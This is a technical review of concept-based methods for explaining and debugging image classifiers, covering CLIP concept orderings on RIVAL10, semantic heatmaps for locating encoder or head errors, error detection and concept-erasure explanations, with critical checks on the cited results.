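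Two other studies suggest possible causes. *When are Lemons Purple?* (2022) found that CLIP names the colour of a single object almost perfectly, but often gives the wrong object's colour when the image contains two. The proposed explanation is that CLIP treats an image as a bag of concepts, in which "lemon" already accounts for "yellow". If "truck" accounts for "wheels" in the same way, a truck without visible wheels would still match the text. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) found that CLIP's text encoder is worse at identifying parts of objects than whole objects, although language models connected to CLIP's image encoder can identify the parts. These language models read the encoder's output for each patch of the image, whereas Con_spec uses a single embedding, which may have lost the information about parts. The embedding may also contain this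 information but the text direction may fail to capture it, in which case a concept vector fitted to labelled images from within one class would do better.

### Separating the part from the class, and presence from use

RIVAL10's attribute labels allow a direct test of whether the wheels direction follows visible wheels or the truck class. The test would split the truck images by whether annotators marked wheels and compare how often "wheels > ears" holds in each group. The satisfaction probability should be clearly lower in the group without marked wheels if the direction follows visible wheels, and about equal in both groups if it follows the class. Both probabilities could be close to 100% in either case, so the margin between the wheels and ears scores is a better measure than which score is higher. Ordering two concepts that both vary among trucks would be better still. For example,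 "text > wheels" should hold for a lettered van whose wheels are out of view and fail for a plain lorry seen from the side. No published study appears to have run this test on RIVAL10's orderings, and the closest is the comparison by Kazmierczak and colleagues.

Errors in the labels would be a problem. In checks on the first round of annotation, Moayeri and colleagues measured an average recall of 0.84, so annotators missed about one in six attributes that were present. In the second round, annotators drew the outlines and could remove false marks but not add missing ones. Suppose wheels are visible in 95% of trucks and annotators missed 16% of those. Then 15% of all trucks would be unmarked by mistake and 5% correctly, so three quarters of the "no wheels" group would have visible wheels. An analyst would have to recheck that group by hand, which would take an afternoon, since the dataset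 has 2,523 trucks.

With the outlines, a cleaner test is to cover each truck's marked wheels in grey and measure how the lead of "wheels" over "ears" changes, then cover an equal area elsewhere on the truck as a control. Both pictures come from the same photograph, so close-ups no longer distort the comparison, although a grey disc under a truck may still look like a wheel.

Running the classifier on the same edited pictures would show whether it uses the wheels, which an ordering of concepts cannot show. Moayeri and colleagues did this half of the experiment when they introduced RIVAL10. They excluded attributes like "metallic" that apply to the whole object, covered the others one at a time, and measured the accuracy of a wide range of classifiers, including a ResNet18. For most combinations of attribute and model, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The largest average drop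 was about 3.5 points, for CLIP models with a ResNet image encoder.

They concluded that attributes people find informative are not very important to these classifiers. But a classifier might use the wheels and still recognise a truck without them, because trucks have several other identifying features. The result still shows that "wheels > ears" can hold for nearly every truck a model recognises, even when covering the wheels changes few of its predictions.

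## Concept orderings used to locate errors in a classifier

An ordering such as "wheels > ears" may hold for nearly every truck a classifier recognises and fail for many that it misclassifies. If so, an engineer could use the failed orderings to find out what went wrong. Hu and colleagues built a debugging method on this idea, using the same ResNet18, linear map and 18 RIVAL10 attributes as the Con_spec experiments. They also used CLIP to judge whether each mistake came from the encoder or the head, and tried to detect mistakes while the classifier was running.

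### Grids of orderings

The main tool is the semantic heatmap, a grid with the 18 concepts along both sides. Each of its 324 cells represents one ordering. For a single image, the cell contains 1 if the ordering holds and 0 if it doesn't. For a group of images, it contains the satisfaction probability. The grid contains 153 separate comparisons, because 18 cells compare a concept with itself and the rest form mirrored pairs. For example, if "wheels > tail" holds in 80% of images, "tail > wheels" holds in the other 20% (ignoring ties).

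To compare two groups of images S and T, such as correctly and incorrectly classified trucks, Hu and colleagues subtract one grid from the other:

$$D_{ij}=\left|P_S(con_i>con_j)-P_T(con_i>con_j)\right|$$

A large value means the ordering separates the groups. Because it is an absolute value, it doesn't show whether the ordering holds more often or less often among the errors.

Within one image, the orderings are transitive. If wheels > tail and tail > beak, then wheels > beak, because all three comparisons come from one list of scores. Majorities over several images need not be transitive, which is known in voting theory as Condorcet's paradox. Suppose three images rank the concepts A, B and C from strongest to weakest as ABC, BCA and CAB. Then A ranks above B in the first and third images, B above C in the first and second, and C above A in the second and third. Each ordering holds in two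 thirds of the images, but no single image can satisfy all three.

This matters when someone reads a grid as a typical ranking, or rounds its probabilities to 0 and 1. One image can satisfy at most two of the three orderings, so for any group of images

$$P(A>B)+P(B>C)+P(C>A)\le 2$$

All three can therefore reach a threshold only if it is no higher than 2/3. For detecting errors, Hu and colleagues rounded at 0.6, which is low enough to allow such a cycle. A cycle of k concepts is possible up to a threshold of (k − 1)/k, so ruling out every cycle among 18 concepts requires a threshold above 17/18, or about 94%. They don't report whether their grids contain cycles. Cycles seem most likely in grids for errors, which can mix images from several true classes with different rankings.

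Averaging also removes information about which orderings hold in the same images. If each of the 72 truck orderings holds in 99% of images, the share of images that satisfy all 72 could be anywhere from 28% to 99%.

### Assigning an error to the encoder or the head

To locate an error, Hu and colleagues take an image that the ResNet18 gets wrong and CLIP gets right. Let κ(v) be the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine with v. They apply κ to CLIP's own image embedding g(x) and to the ResNet18's embedding after the linear map:

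$$\begin{aligned}\kappa(Mf(x)+d)\neq\kappa(g(x))&:\ \text{encoder error}\\ \kappa(Mf(x)+d)=\kappa(g(x))&:\ \text{head error}\end{aligned}$$

When the ResNet18 misclassifies an image but CLIP's text embeddings still identify the correct class from the ResNet18's mapped embedding, Hu and colleagues attribute the error to the head rather than the encoder. In one head error, the ResNet18 classified a ship as a dog although its mapped embedding was closest to "ship". An image can involve both faults, but they count such cases as encoder errors because repairing the encoder also requires updating the head.

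The ResNet18 misclassified 163 test images. CLIP classified 145 of them correctly, and the rule attributed 61 of those errors to the encoder and 84 to the head. The rule doesn't work for the other 18, because it treats CLIP's answer as the truth. This reliance on CLIP also limits the kinds of fault that the method can examine. Hu and colleagues couldn't use it to locate errors caused by lighting, because CLIP's accuracy fell to 14.8% when they changed the brightness of the images.

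The linear map turns each class's text embedding into a direction in the ResNet18's embedding space, plus a constant. The ten classes thus form a second linear head, built from text, which the rule compares with the trained one. A mistake by the trained head counts as a head error if the text-based head classifies the image correctly, which is good evidence that the embedding contains the information needed. It counts as an encoder error if the text-based head is also wrong. In that case the encoder may have lost the information, but the map could also have distorted it, and another linear head might still succeed.

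### Damaging the network on purpose

To test the rule, Hu and colleagues randomised some of the network's weights and checked whether the rule located the errors correctly. They changed two neurons in every convolutional layer of the encoder in one copy of the network, and only the final classification layer in another. They also damaged residual block 3, a section of the encoder, and applied the rule with two different boundaries between encoder and head.

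| Location of the damage | Encoder errors | Head errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 84 |
| Encoder | 4,271 | 405 |
| Head | 101 | 4,571 |
| Residual block 3, treated as part of the encoder | 1,183 | 3,064 |
| Residual block 3, treated as part of the head | 438 | 3,809 |

The results for the encoder and the head came out as expected, but both networks were so badly damaged that they misclassified nearly all of the roughly 5,000 test images. In the network with the damaged encoder, the 405 head errors are about 9% of that network's errors. With ten classes, a mapped embedding that had lost all information about the image would match the correct class about that often by chance.

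The test of the head was also easier than it looks, because the rule uses the encoder, the map and CLIP, but not the head's weights. Damaging the head therefore can't change the label an image would get, only whether the image counts as an error and needs a label. The 4,571 head errors are images whose mapped embeddings already pointed to the correct class before the head was damaged.

This test does give useful information about the map. The count of encoder errors rose from 61 to 101 although the encoder hadn't changed. If Hu and colleagues kept the same map, the mapped embedding must point to the wrong class for at least 40 images that the original ResNet18 classified correctly. The encoder was good enough for those images, so the fault lies in the map or in CLIP's text embeddings, and some of the original 61 encoder errors may have the same cause. But these 40 are only about 1% of the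 images the ResNet18 got right, whereas the mapped class was wrong for 42% of the ResNet18's errors that were tested. So the mapped embeddings reflect something about the classifier's mistakes.

When residual block 3 was counted as part of the encoder, 72% of the errors produced by damaging it were head errors. Hu and colleagues call this surprising, since damage to the encoder should produce mostly encoder errors. Counting the block as part of the head reduced the share of encoder errors from 28% to 10%. They take this shift as a sign that trying different boundaries could help locate faults layer by layer, but leave the question to later work.

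They don't explain the result. The damage may have moved the embedding in a way that misled the trained head more than the text-based head. The rule would then classify the mistake as a head error even though the fault began in the encoder. The same could be true of many of the 84 head errors in the undamaged network, so an engineer who retrained only the head because of that figure might be repairing the wrong part.

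### What the grids showed for trucks

The ResNet18 correctly classified 474 of the 502 trucks in the test set. Most of the 72 expected orderings held in a large share of those 474 images. The exceptions were "metallic > tail" and, as in the Con_spec experiments, orderings that involve "text". Some orderings between two irrelevant concepts also held often, including "tail > beak". Hu and colleagues suggest that other things in the pictures, or links between relevant and irrelevant concepts, could explain these.

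A simpler explanation is that the "tail" direction scores fairly high on almost any image. This would make "tail > beak" hold and "metallic > tail" fail even if no truck looked as if it had a tail. The concept strengths are not mean-centred, and centring would remove such a constant advantage. The word also occurs in phrases such as "tail lights", so the direction could respond to vehicles. Comparing "tail > beak" in trucks with the same ordering in frogs and ships would help distinguish these explanations.

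Of the 28 misclassified trucks, CLIP got 22 right, and the rule divided these 22 into 8 encoder errors and 14 head errors. For the encoder errors, ten of the expected orderings differed by 0.25 to 0.45 from those for the correctly classified trucks. Four of these ten had "wheels" as the stronger concept and four had "text". For the head errors, only "wheels > wings" and "text > tail" differed by more than 0.2. Over the whole grid, the average difference was 0.115 for encoder errors and 0.077 for head errors. Hu and colleagues see this as support for the rule, because a grid describes the encoder's output and should change more when the encoder is at fault. They also conclude that the model seems to have particular trouble with images that contain wheels or text.

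These averages are about what chance would produce. If an ordering holds in 90% of correctly classified trucks, the share measured in a random sample of 8 of those trucks would differ from 90% by 0.086 on average, and in a sample of 14 by 0.066. For an ordering that holds in half of them, the average differences would be 0.137 and 0.105. Sample size alone would make the average difference about 1.3 times as large for the encoder errors, and the measured ratio is 1.5. A few of the larger differences may also be due to chance, though a drop of 0.45 in an ordering that usually holds is unlikely to be. Drawing many random sets of 8 and 14 correctly classified trucks would show how large a difference must be before chance is an unlikely explanation.

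Locating errors this way is also somewhat circular, because an encoder error is by definition an image whose mapped embedding looks like another class. Kazmierczak and colleagues found that the strength of a part in CLIP depends far more on the object's class than on whether the part is visible. If this holds for "wheels", its strength will fall in any truck whose embedding looks like a ship or a frog, whether or not the encoder has a specific problem with wheels. All four "wheels" orderings can also fail when that one concept drops in the ranking, so they are not four separate findings.

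### Adversarial images

Hu and colleagues applied the same analysis to adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to make a classifier fail. When they allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8/255 of its range, the ResNet18 got every image wrong, and the rule labelled 93% of the failures as encoder errors. The design almost guarantees a high percentage, because an attack can't alter the head's weights and can succeed only by moving the embedding. The 93% figure also means that this movement usually misled the text-based head.

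Most of the relevant truck orderings changed under this attack, including "wheels > tail" and "metallic > long snout". A few, such as "rectangular > horns" and "long > ears", changed by no more than 0.05, and Hu and colleagues call these robust. They also describe the ResNet18 as robust to a second attack, which limited the total length of the change to 8/255 and left accuracy at 96.3%. This is far stricter than limiting the change in each value to 8/255, which would allow a total length of about 12 in a 224 × 224 colour image, nearly 400 times as much. Accuracy therefore stayed high because the second attack was very weak.

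### Detecting errors at run time

While a classifier is in use, nobody knows the true class of a new image. Hu and colleagues therefore prepared two grids for each class that the ResNet18 can predict, one from correctly classified images and one from errors. They set each cell to 1 if its probability was at least 0.6 and to 0 otherwise. For a new image, they computed its own grid of 0s and 1s and measured the overlap with each prepared grid. With U and V for the sets of cells that contain 1, the overlap is

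$$\mathrm{IoU}(U,V)=\frac{|U\cap V|}{|U\cup V|}$$

The detector flags the image if its grid overlaps more with the error grid. It needs only the linear map, so CLIP doesn't have to run on each new image. They built the grids from 75% of the test images and tested the detector on the rest. They chose the threshold of 0.6 because it gave the highest detection accuracy. They don't mention using separate images to choose it, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

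The paper's introduction reports a detection accuracy of about 80% for both adversarial images and ordinary misclassifications. That figure fits most of the results for adversarial images. The detector flagged 63% to 74% of altered images and correctly passed 79% to 95% of unaltered ones for all but the very weak attack. The average of the two rates ranged from 74% to 84%. For the very weak attack, it flagged 10% of altered images and 8% of unaltered ones.

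The results for ordinary misclassifications don't support the figure of 80%, and they are inconsistent with one another:

| Predicted class | Errors detected | Correct predictions not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | 80% | 61.0% |
| Car | 50% | 84.6% |
| Plane | 100% | 92.1% |
| Ship | 50% | 42.7% |
| Cat | 100% | 93.8% |
| Dog | 75% | 86.7% |
| Equine | 50% | 7.7% |
| Deer | 66.7% | 85.5% |
| Frog | 66.7% | 71.8% |
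| Bird | 100% | 96.1% |
| Total as published | 16.3% | 95.1% |

The detector caught at least 50% of the errors in every class, so no weighting of the classes can give a total of 16.3%. The simple average is 74%. The total of 95.1% for correct predictions doesn't fit the class results either. Their average is 72%, and the total would be possible only if more than half of the images were classified as birds. In the columns for adversarial images, the totals are close to the class averages. Hu and colleagues attribute the low total to the small number of misclassified images available for building the grids. That could explain poor detection, but not a total lower than the rate for every class.

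Either the totals come from a different calculation that the paper doesn't describe, or some of the numbers are wrong. Hu and colleagues posted only one version of the preprint, in March 2025, and no correction. Their abstract for a conference talk that April gives no detection rate. Until they explain the totals, neither 80% nor 16.3% is safe to cite for misclassifications.

Even the class percentages are computed from very few images. A quarter of 163 errors is about 41, or about four per class, so the 80% for trucks may be four images out of five. The detector would also raise many false alarms, because the ResNet18 makes only about 33 mistakes per 1,000 images. At the rates averaged over classes, the detector would catch 24 of those mistakes and also flag about 270 correct predictions. At the published totals, it would catch 5 and flag about 47 correct predictions. Either way, no more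 than about one in ten flagged images would be a real mistake.

The paper doesn't compare the detector with simpler methods, but its other results allow a rough comparison. Running CLIP alongside the ResNet18 and flagging every disagreement would catch at least 145 of the 163 errors, with false alarms on about 1% of correct predictions. Hu and colleagues rule this out because CLIP takes too much computation. Comparing the ResNet18's prediction with the class closest to its mapped embedding would take less computation, and it needs the same linear map as the grids. This check would catch at least the 84 head errors, or 52% of all errors, and the results for the damaged head suggest false alarms on only 1% or 2% of correct predictions. The grids would have to outperform this check to be worth using as detectors.

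### Later work on concepts and classifier errors

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model and one dataset, so their results may not generalise. *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) includes semantic heatmaps and the encoder-or-head rule in SemaLens, a proposed set of tools for checking vision systems in aircraft and vehicles, but reports no new tests of either technique.

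In *CAFD*, Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026) use concepts to predict errors on larger datasets, but without orderings. They argue that a dataset with many classes needs many more concepts, which would make the grids too large. Storage may be manageable, since two grids of 0s and 1s per class would take about 250 megabytes for 1,000 concepts and 1,000 classes. Finding enough misclassified images to fill a million cells for every class looks harder.

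Their alternative keeps one number per concept, the concept failure ratio:

$$\mathrm{CFR}(c)=\frac{\text{misclassified training images that have concept } c}{\text{all training images that have concept } c}$$

An image counts as having the ten concepts most similar to its embedding in CLIP's space. A logistic regression takes the ten ratios for a new image, the classifier's output scores, a measure of the classifier's uncertainty and the labels of similar training images. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues used the result to choose which unlabelled images people should check first. They grouped similar failures into distinct faults, then scored each method by dividing the number of faults it found by the most that its selected images could have revealed. With enough effort to label 1% of ImageNet's test images, their method scored 0.81. The best of five existing methods, which used only the classifier's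 output probabilities, scored 0.76.

This comparison includes the baselines that Hu and colleagues left out, and covers three classifiers and three datasets. But it doesn't test the full method without the concept ratios, so it remains unclear how much the concepts contribute. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues report that the ratios were among the most influential inputs to the regression. Even so, a high ratio for "fur" might mean only that the classifier often confuses furry animals, not that fur causes its mistakes.

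Three members of Hu's team, working with Canizales and colleagues, have since used a different technique to test whether concepts cause misclassifications. They erase concepts from the embeddings of misclassified images and check whether the prediction changes.

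## Erasing concepts to find the sets a prediction depends on

A misclassified truck may score high on "taxi", "van" and "road", and failed orderings don't show which of these, if any, led to the mistake. Canizales and colleagues erase concepts to look for the smallest sets that are enough to keep a prediction, and the smallest sets whose removal changes it.

### Why erasing one concept at a time isn't enough

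Suppose wheels add 3 points to the truck score's lead over the next class, lettering adds 3 and a road adds 1, and a constant of 2 is subtracted from the total. With all three present, the lead is 5. Erasing either the wheels or the lettering reduces it to 2, and erasing the road reduces it to 4. The prediction stays "truck" each time, so an analyst who erased concepts one at a time would conclude that the classifier uses none of them. Erasing the wheels and lettering together reduces the lead to −1, which changes the prediction.

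Canizales and colleagues call {wheels, lettering} a contrastive explanation, which is a set whose erasure changes the prediction although erasing any smaller part of it does not. An abductive explanation is a set that is enough to keep the prediction whichever other concepts are erased, and that has no smaller subset with the same property. In the example, {wheels} and {lettering} are both abductive explanations. Write V for the vocabulary, k for the original prediction and ŷ(z∖Y) for the prediction after erasing the set Y from the embedding z. The two conditions on a set X are then

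$$\begin{aligned}\text{erasing } X \text{ changes the prediction}&:\quad \hat y(z\setminus X)\neq k\\ X \text{ is enough to keep it}&:\quad \hat y(z\setminus Y)=k\ \text{ for every } Y\subseteq V\setminus X\end{aligned}$$

Every abductive explanation shares at least one concept with every contrastive one. If they shared none, erasing the contrastive set would leave the abductive set intact, and the prediction would have to both change and stay the same. One of the paper's search algorithms uses this fact to find both kinds of explanation together.

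Neither condition mentions the correct class. Erasing "taxi" from a misclassified truck counts as a contrastive explanation even if the new prediction is "ship".

### The monotonicity assumption

The condition for keeping a prediction takes a lot of computation to check. With 300 concepts and one of them kept, there are 2²⁹⁹ (about 10⁹⁰) ways to choose which of the others to erase. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the head is monotonic, meaning that if the prediction is still k after some concepts are erased, restoring any of them won't change it. They then need to run the head only once, with every concept outside X erased.

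The assumption fails when a concept counts against the predicted class. Suppose the truck is on a ferry, and "sea" takes 2 points off the truck class's lead. The full image still has a lead of 3. Keeping only the wheels gives a lead of 1, so {wheels} passes the single check. But restoring the sea brings the lead down to −1, so the wheels alone are not enough.

To see how often this happens, they took the 50 most widely shared abductive explanations for a group of images and restored up to ten random concepts, one at a time, in five images per explanation. Across the eight groups for which they completed this test, the prediction survived in 53% to 99% of cases, and in five groups the figure was below 76%. They say the assumption holds in "the great majority" of cases, which overstates the lower figures. A single failure also disproves the claim that a set is enough whatever happens to the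 other concepts. Their abductive explanations are therefore better read as sets of concepts that preserve the prediction when every other word in the vocabulary is erased.

For contrastive explanations, they prove that the simpler check gives the right definition without the assumption, and conclude that violations don't affect the algorithms. That conclusion holds for their exhaustive search, which tries small sets first, but not for the procedure that shrinks a large set by dropping one concept at a time. Suppose that erasing {A, B, C} or {A} alone changes the prediction, but erasing any two of the three doesn't. The procedure tries each pair, finds that none changes the prediction, and stops at three concepts, although erasing A alone would be enough. Some of the longer contrastive explanations may be longer than necessary for this reason.

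### Three ways to erase a concept

Concept vectors overlap, so removing one usually weakens others. For example, the concept vectors c₁ = (1, 0) and c₂ = (0.5, 0.866) are 60 degrees apart. The embedding z = (0.8, 0.6) has a score, or dot product, of 0.80 with c₁ and 0.92 with c₂. Plain projection subtracts the part of z that lies along c₁ and leaves (0, 0.6). This erases c₁ but also cuts the score for c₂ from 0.92 to 0.52. If the prediction changed, an analyst couldn't tell whether erasing c₁ or weakening c₂ caused it.

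Canizales and colleagues' own method, orthogonal erasure, looks for the smallest change that sets the erased scores to zero and keeps all the others. Put the concept vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix C, and let t be the list of target scores, with 0 for each erased concept and the original score for the rest. The solution is

$$r=z-C\,G^{+}\big(C^{\top}z-t\big),\qquad G=C^{\top}C$$

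where G⁺ is the inverse of G, or its pseudoinverse if some concept vectors are combinations of others. In the example, the first number of r must be 0, and 0.866 times the second must equal 0.92. The result is (0, 1.06).

SpLiCE, whose mean-centring Canizales and colleagues also adopt, rebuilds the embedding as a sum of a few concept vectors with weights that can't be negative. Erasing a set X then means leaving its members out of the sum:

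$$w=\arg\min_{w\ge 0}\ \|Cw-z\|^2+2\lambda\|w\|_1,\qquad r=\sum_{j\notin X}w_j c_j$$

The penalty λ keeps most weights at zero. Without the penalty, the weights in the example are 0.45 for c₁ and 0.69 for c₂. Removing the c₁ term leaves the vector 0.69c₂ = (0.35, 0.60).

| Embedding | Value | Score of c₁ | Score of c₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Plain projection | (0, 0.6) | 0 | 0.52 |
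| Orthogonal erasure | (0, 1.06) | 0 | 0.92 |
| SpLiCE | (0.35, 0.60) | 0.35 | 0.69 |

SpLiCE therefore doesn't meet Canizales and colleagues' definition of erasure, which requires the concept's strength to be zero, because c₂ overlaps with c₁ and so some of c₁ remains. Orthogonal erasure meets that requirement, but it preserves dot products, whereas they define strength as a cosine. In the example, the cosine with c₂ drops from 0.92 to 0.87. Plain projection gives the same cosine, because (0, 0.6) and (0, 1.06) point the same way. CLIP's zero-shot classifier uses only cosines, so it would give the same predictions for both. With more than two dimensions, the two methods generally give different directions.

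Keeping the other scores fixed can require a large edit. Orthogonal erasure moves the embedding by a distance equal to the concept's score divided by the length of the part of the concept's vector that is orthogonal to all the other concept vectors. In the example, that distance is 0.8/0.866 = 0.92, compared with 0.80 for plain projection. If the two vectors had a cosine of 0.9, the most that Canizales and colleagues allow between two words, the distance would be 1.84, nearly twice the embedding's length. With 299 other words held fixed, the orthogonal part of the "wheels" vector may be small and have little to do with wheels.

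SpLiCE alters the embedding even when no concept is erased, because a few words can't reproduce it exactly. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* reports that the rebuilt embeddings were often no closer to the originals in cosine similarity than embeddings built from random vectors, although the SpLiCE embeddings classified images much better. In the same paper's test on photographs of faces, erasing "glasses" and "eyewear" lowered zero-shot accuracy at detecting glasses from 0.88 to 0.69, while accuracy for gender fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. This is good evidence that the edit was selective, but glasses and gender have little to do with each other, and related concepts such as wheels and trucks are harder to separate.

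The third method, LEACE, doesn't use text vectors. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, start from images labelled for whether the concept is present. They prove that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at the concept exactly when images with and without it have the same average embedding. LEACE achieves this with the smallest average squared change:

$$r=z-W^{+}P\,W(z-\mu)$$

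Here μ is the average embedding. W rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction, P picks out the directions that vary with the concept label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a single concept, the embedding moves along the line between the average embeddings of images with and without the concept.

Canizales and colleagues fitted LEACE on 500 images, using labels they describe as assigned by people. They don't explain where the labels for hundreds of general words came from, and neither of their datasets includes them. If the labels came from CLIP's own scores, LEACE would reproduce the faults of the text directions.

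### When erasing the concept also erases the class

Images with wheels are mostly vehicles, so the line between average images with and without wheels also runs roughly from animals to vehicles. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that LEACE can't avoid this problem. Suppose that, after erasure, trucks with and without wheels have the same average embedding, m₁, and all other images have the average m₀ whether or not they show wheels. The difference between the average image with wheels and the average image without them is then

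$$\beta\,(m_1-m_0)$$

where β is the share of trucks among images with wheels minus their share among images without. LEACE makes this difference zero. If β isn't zero, m₁ and m₀ must be equal, and the average embedding no longer separates trucks from other images. The only alternative is that the starting assumption is false, so that a linear classifier can still detect wheels within a class.

A prediction may therefore change after LEACE because the edit removed information about trucks, even if the classifier did not rely on wheels. He and colleagues studied how to hide sensitive attributes in shared medical embeddings, but their result applies equally to explanations. They tested LEACE with four image encoders and 85 pairs of facial attributes. The erased attribute remained detectable within classes for every encoder, and the damage to the other attribute was close to what their formula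 predicted.

The variant TC-LEACE equalises the averages within each class instead. A truck prediction that changed after this edit would be better evidence that the classifier uses wheels. But fitting TC-LEACE requires labelled images of trucks without visible wheels, which may be scarce.

Canizales and colleagues' round trips through CLIP's space suggest that erasure there can also remove too little. They picked images with wheels and no ears, erased a concept on the way, and measured the strength of wheels with a CAV. It was 0.92 before erasure, 0.79 after they erased "wheels" and 0.84 after they erased "ears". Erasing "wheels" thus lowered the strength by only 0.05 or 0.06 more than erasing "ears". They count an erasure as successful if the strength falls at all, but by the CAV's measure most of the wheels concept remained, so an unchanged prediction wouldn't show that the classifier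 ignores wheels.

### Results for five models

Canizales and colleagues examined two ResNet18s, two VGG19s, and CLIP used as a zero-shot classifier. One ResNet18 and one VGG19 classified RIVAL10, the other two networks classified EuroSAT, a set of satellite images showing ten kinds of land use, and CLIP classified both datasets. The vocabulary had 150 words for CLIP, 300 for the ResNets and 200 for the VGGs.

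The vocabulary started as about 13,000 common words from image captions. Removing function words, near-duplicates and words too similar to the class names left 1,500. The final vocabulary consisted of those with the largest average strength, positive or negative, on the images under study. The analysis included only images for which erasing the whole vocabulary changed the prediction, so the results apply only to images that the vocabulary could explain. For CLIP on RIVAL10, erasing a vocabulary of 150 words changed the prediction for at least 75% of images with each erasure method.

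For each group of images, such as correctly classified cars, they counted how often each explanation occurred. To test stability, they split a group at random and compared the five most common explanations in each half. In most cases the lists overlapped substantially. They consider this very unlikely by chance, given the thousands of possible explanations, and conclude that these are general explanations of the model's behaviour.

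Exceeding the overlap expected from chance selection is too easy a standard for the lists from the two halves. Erasing any fixed direction tends to affect images of one class in similar ways, so even meaningless vectors could produce stable lists. If a text vector represents the wrong thing, or a map distorts it, the error is the same in both halves, so comparing them wouldn't reveal it. The overlap does show that the lists don't depend on a few unusual photographs.

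Coverage was also high. In all four groups in the main results, at least one erasure method needed no more than five explanations to account for every image, and the next best method usually needed no more than ten. This is less surprising given that many explanations apply to each image, so a few can more easily cover all the images. For cars classified by the ResNet18, the most thorough search with orthogonal erasure found an average of 548 abductive and 1,602 contrastive explanations per image.

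Explanations with one or two concepts applied to more images than longer ones, and Canizales and colleagues conclude that searching for long ones is unnecessary. Short explanations recur more often partly because there are fewer possible ones. A vocabulary of 300 words has 300 single-word sets, 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million triples, so any particular triple will recur less often. One search was also limited to sets of at most two concepts, and another to 250 steps per image. Short explanations are easier to read, but some images may depend on a combination that only a longer set would show.

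The erasure method changes what an explanation means. With orthogonal erasure, the most common abductive explanation for cars was a below-average score for "flight", which kept the prediction in 88% of images when the other 299 words were erased. This may be because CLIP's embedding has 512 dimensions and 300 words span at most 300 of them, so orthogonal erasure leaves at least 212 dimensions untouched, and these may hold much of what identifies the car. SpLiCE discards everything that its chosen words don't account for. Its most common abductive explanation for cars was {wagon, continental, golf, civic}, which applied to only 17% of images.

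Three of those four words are also names of car models. The filter against class names removed words close to "car" but not these. Saying that the classifier relies on "civic" may therefore mean only that it predicts "car" when the picture looks like a car.

LEACE gave almost no abductive explanations. It needs a new calculation for each combination of concepts, and the searches usually reached their ten-hour limit before finding one.

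### "Fairy" fields and "sausage" ships

Some of the most common explanations make no obvious sense. For satellite images of annual crops that CLIP classified correctly, they included "fairy" and "coal". For ships, one was {boat, sausage, wreck, sea}. For images of sea or lakes that CLIP mistook for forest, they included {smoke, rat, duck}. VGG19's explanations for annual crops included "modest", "memorial", "jacket" and "ghost", each covering more than 85% of the images.

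To measure how common this was, Canizales and colleagues asked a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to sort the vocabulary into words relevant and irrelevant to each class. They called an explanation plausible if its positive concepts were relevant and its negative ones irrelevant. For most models, explanations tended to be plausible, with CLIP doing best and VGG19 worst, but many mixed relevant and irrelevant words.

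The language model saw only the words and the class names, so its judgement, like the attribute lists used to score CounTEX, shows whether an explanation fits common knowledge about the class, not whether it fits the classifier. The standard is also inconsistent, because Canizales and colleagues give water in pictures of ships as an example of a spurious concept, but their instructions to the language model list "wet" as relevant to ships.

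For VGG19, they suspect the linear map rather than the classifier, which fits the model's poor results on the round trip through CLIP's space. Even with nothing erased, SpLiCE's rebuilt embeddings also changed VGG19's predictions so often that they dropped the method for those models. But the map can't be the cause of the "fairy" and "sausage" results, because those came from CLIP itself, which needs no map.

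The remaining possible explanations are the classifier, the text direction and the erasure. CLIP may respond to some pattern in ploughed fields that also occurs in pictures captioned "fairy". The vector for "fairy" may represent something else on satellite images, which look unlike most captioned photographs. Or the edit may be so large that removing almost any direction would change the prediction. Fourth, "sausage" may barely matter. If the other three concepts leave the ship score just short of the boundary, any word that adds a little will complete the set. Reporting how far each concept moves the score would reveal such cases.

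The most useful control for the erasure would be to replace "fairy" with random directions, scaled so that each edit moves the embedding equally far. If these changed the prediction about as often as "fairy" did, the result would be due to the edit itself and not the word. This control is needed because Baia and Cavallaro's noise vectors changed many predictions, but Canizales and colleagues don't report it. They did find that explanations covered fewer images when they mixed several classes, but a meaningless direction could also affect one class more than another.

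If "fairy" passed that test, an analyst could then replace its text vector with one fitted to labelled pictures of fairies. If erasing the text vector changed the prediction but erasing the image-based one did not, that would suggest the effect is specific to the text direction. For VGG19, the analyst could fit the image-based vector in the network's own space and erase it there, so that the test doesn't depend on the map. To check whether the whole procedure can identify what a classifier uses, one could train a classifier with a known shortcut, as Nicolson and colleagues did with chest X-rays, and check whether the shortcut appears among the explanations.

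Canizales and colleagues tested some contrastive explanations by editing the photographs. They used an image editor to remove the concepts, for example the sea and freight around a ship, or a deer's antlers and the wildlife behind it. Erasing these concepts from the embedding had changed the prediction, but 96% of the edited photographs kept their original class. The concepts also remained positive in the new embeddings.

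They conclude that the encoder may infer the missing concepts from context. Another explanation is that the "sea" direction partly represents ships, as the results of Kazmierczak and colleagues on visible parts would suggest. Under either explanation, the erasure shows that the prediction depends on a component of the embedding labelled "sea", while the edited photographs suggest that it rarely depends on whether the sea is visible. Predicting how a classifier will behave when a ship is in dry dock requires the result from the photographs.

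They also see signs that the explanations separate different meanings of a word. In the explanation {rack, not industrial} for deer, "rack" would mean antlers, not shelving. This reading is reasonable, but they didn't test it, and it would be easy to find a similar story for many pairs of words.

### Language-anchored decomposition

*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) connects concept names to a classifier without mapping whole embeddings between it and CLIP. For each class, a language model generates 25 short phrases, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. A program draws a small red circle at each point of a grid on the image, typically seven by seven, and CLIP scores how well each marked image matches each phrase. The scores form a rough map of where each concept is in the image.

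Let each row of A hold the classifier's activations at one location, and the same row of S hold CLIP's scores there for the 25 phrases. The method keeps S fixed and finds the matrix B that best reproduces the activations:

$$\min_{B\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\,\|A-SB^{\top}\|_F^2$$

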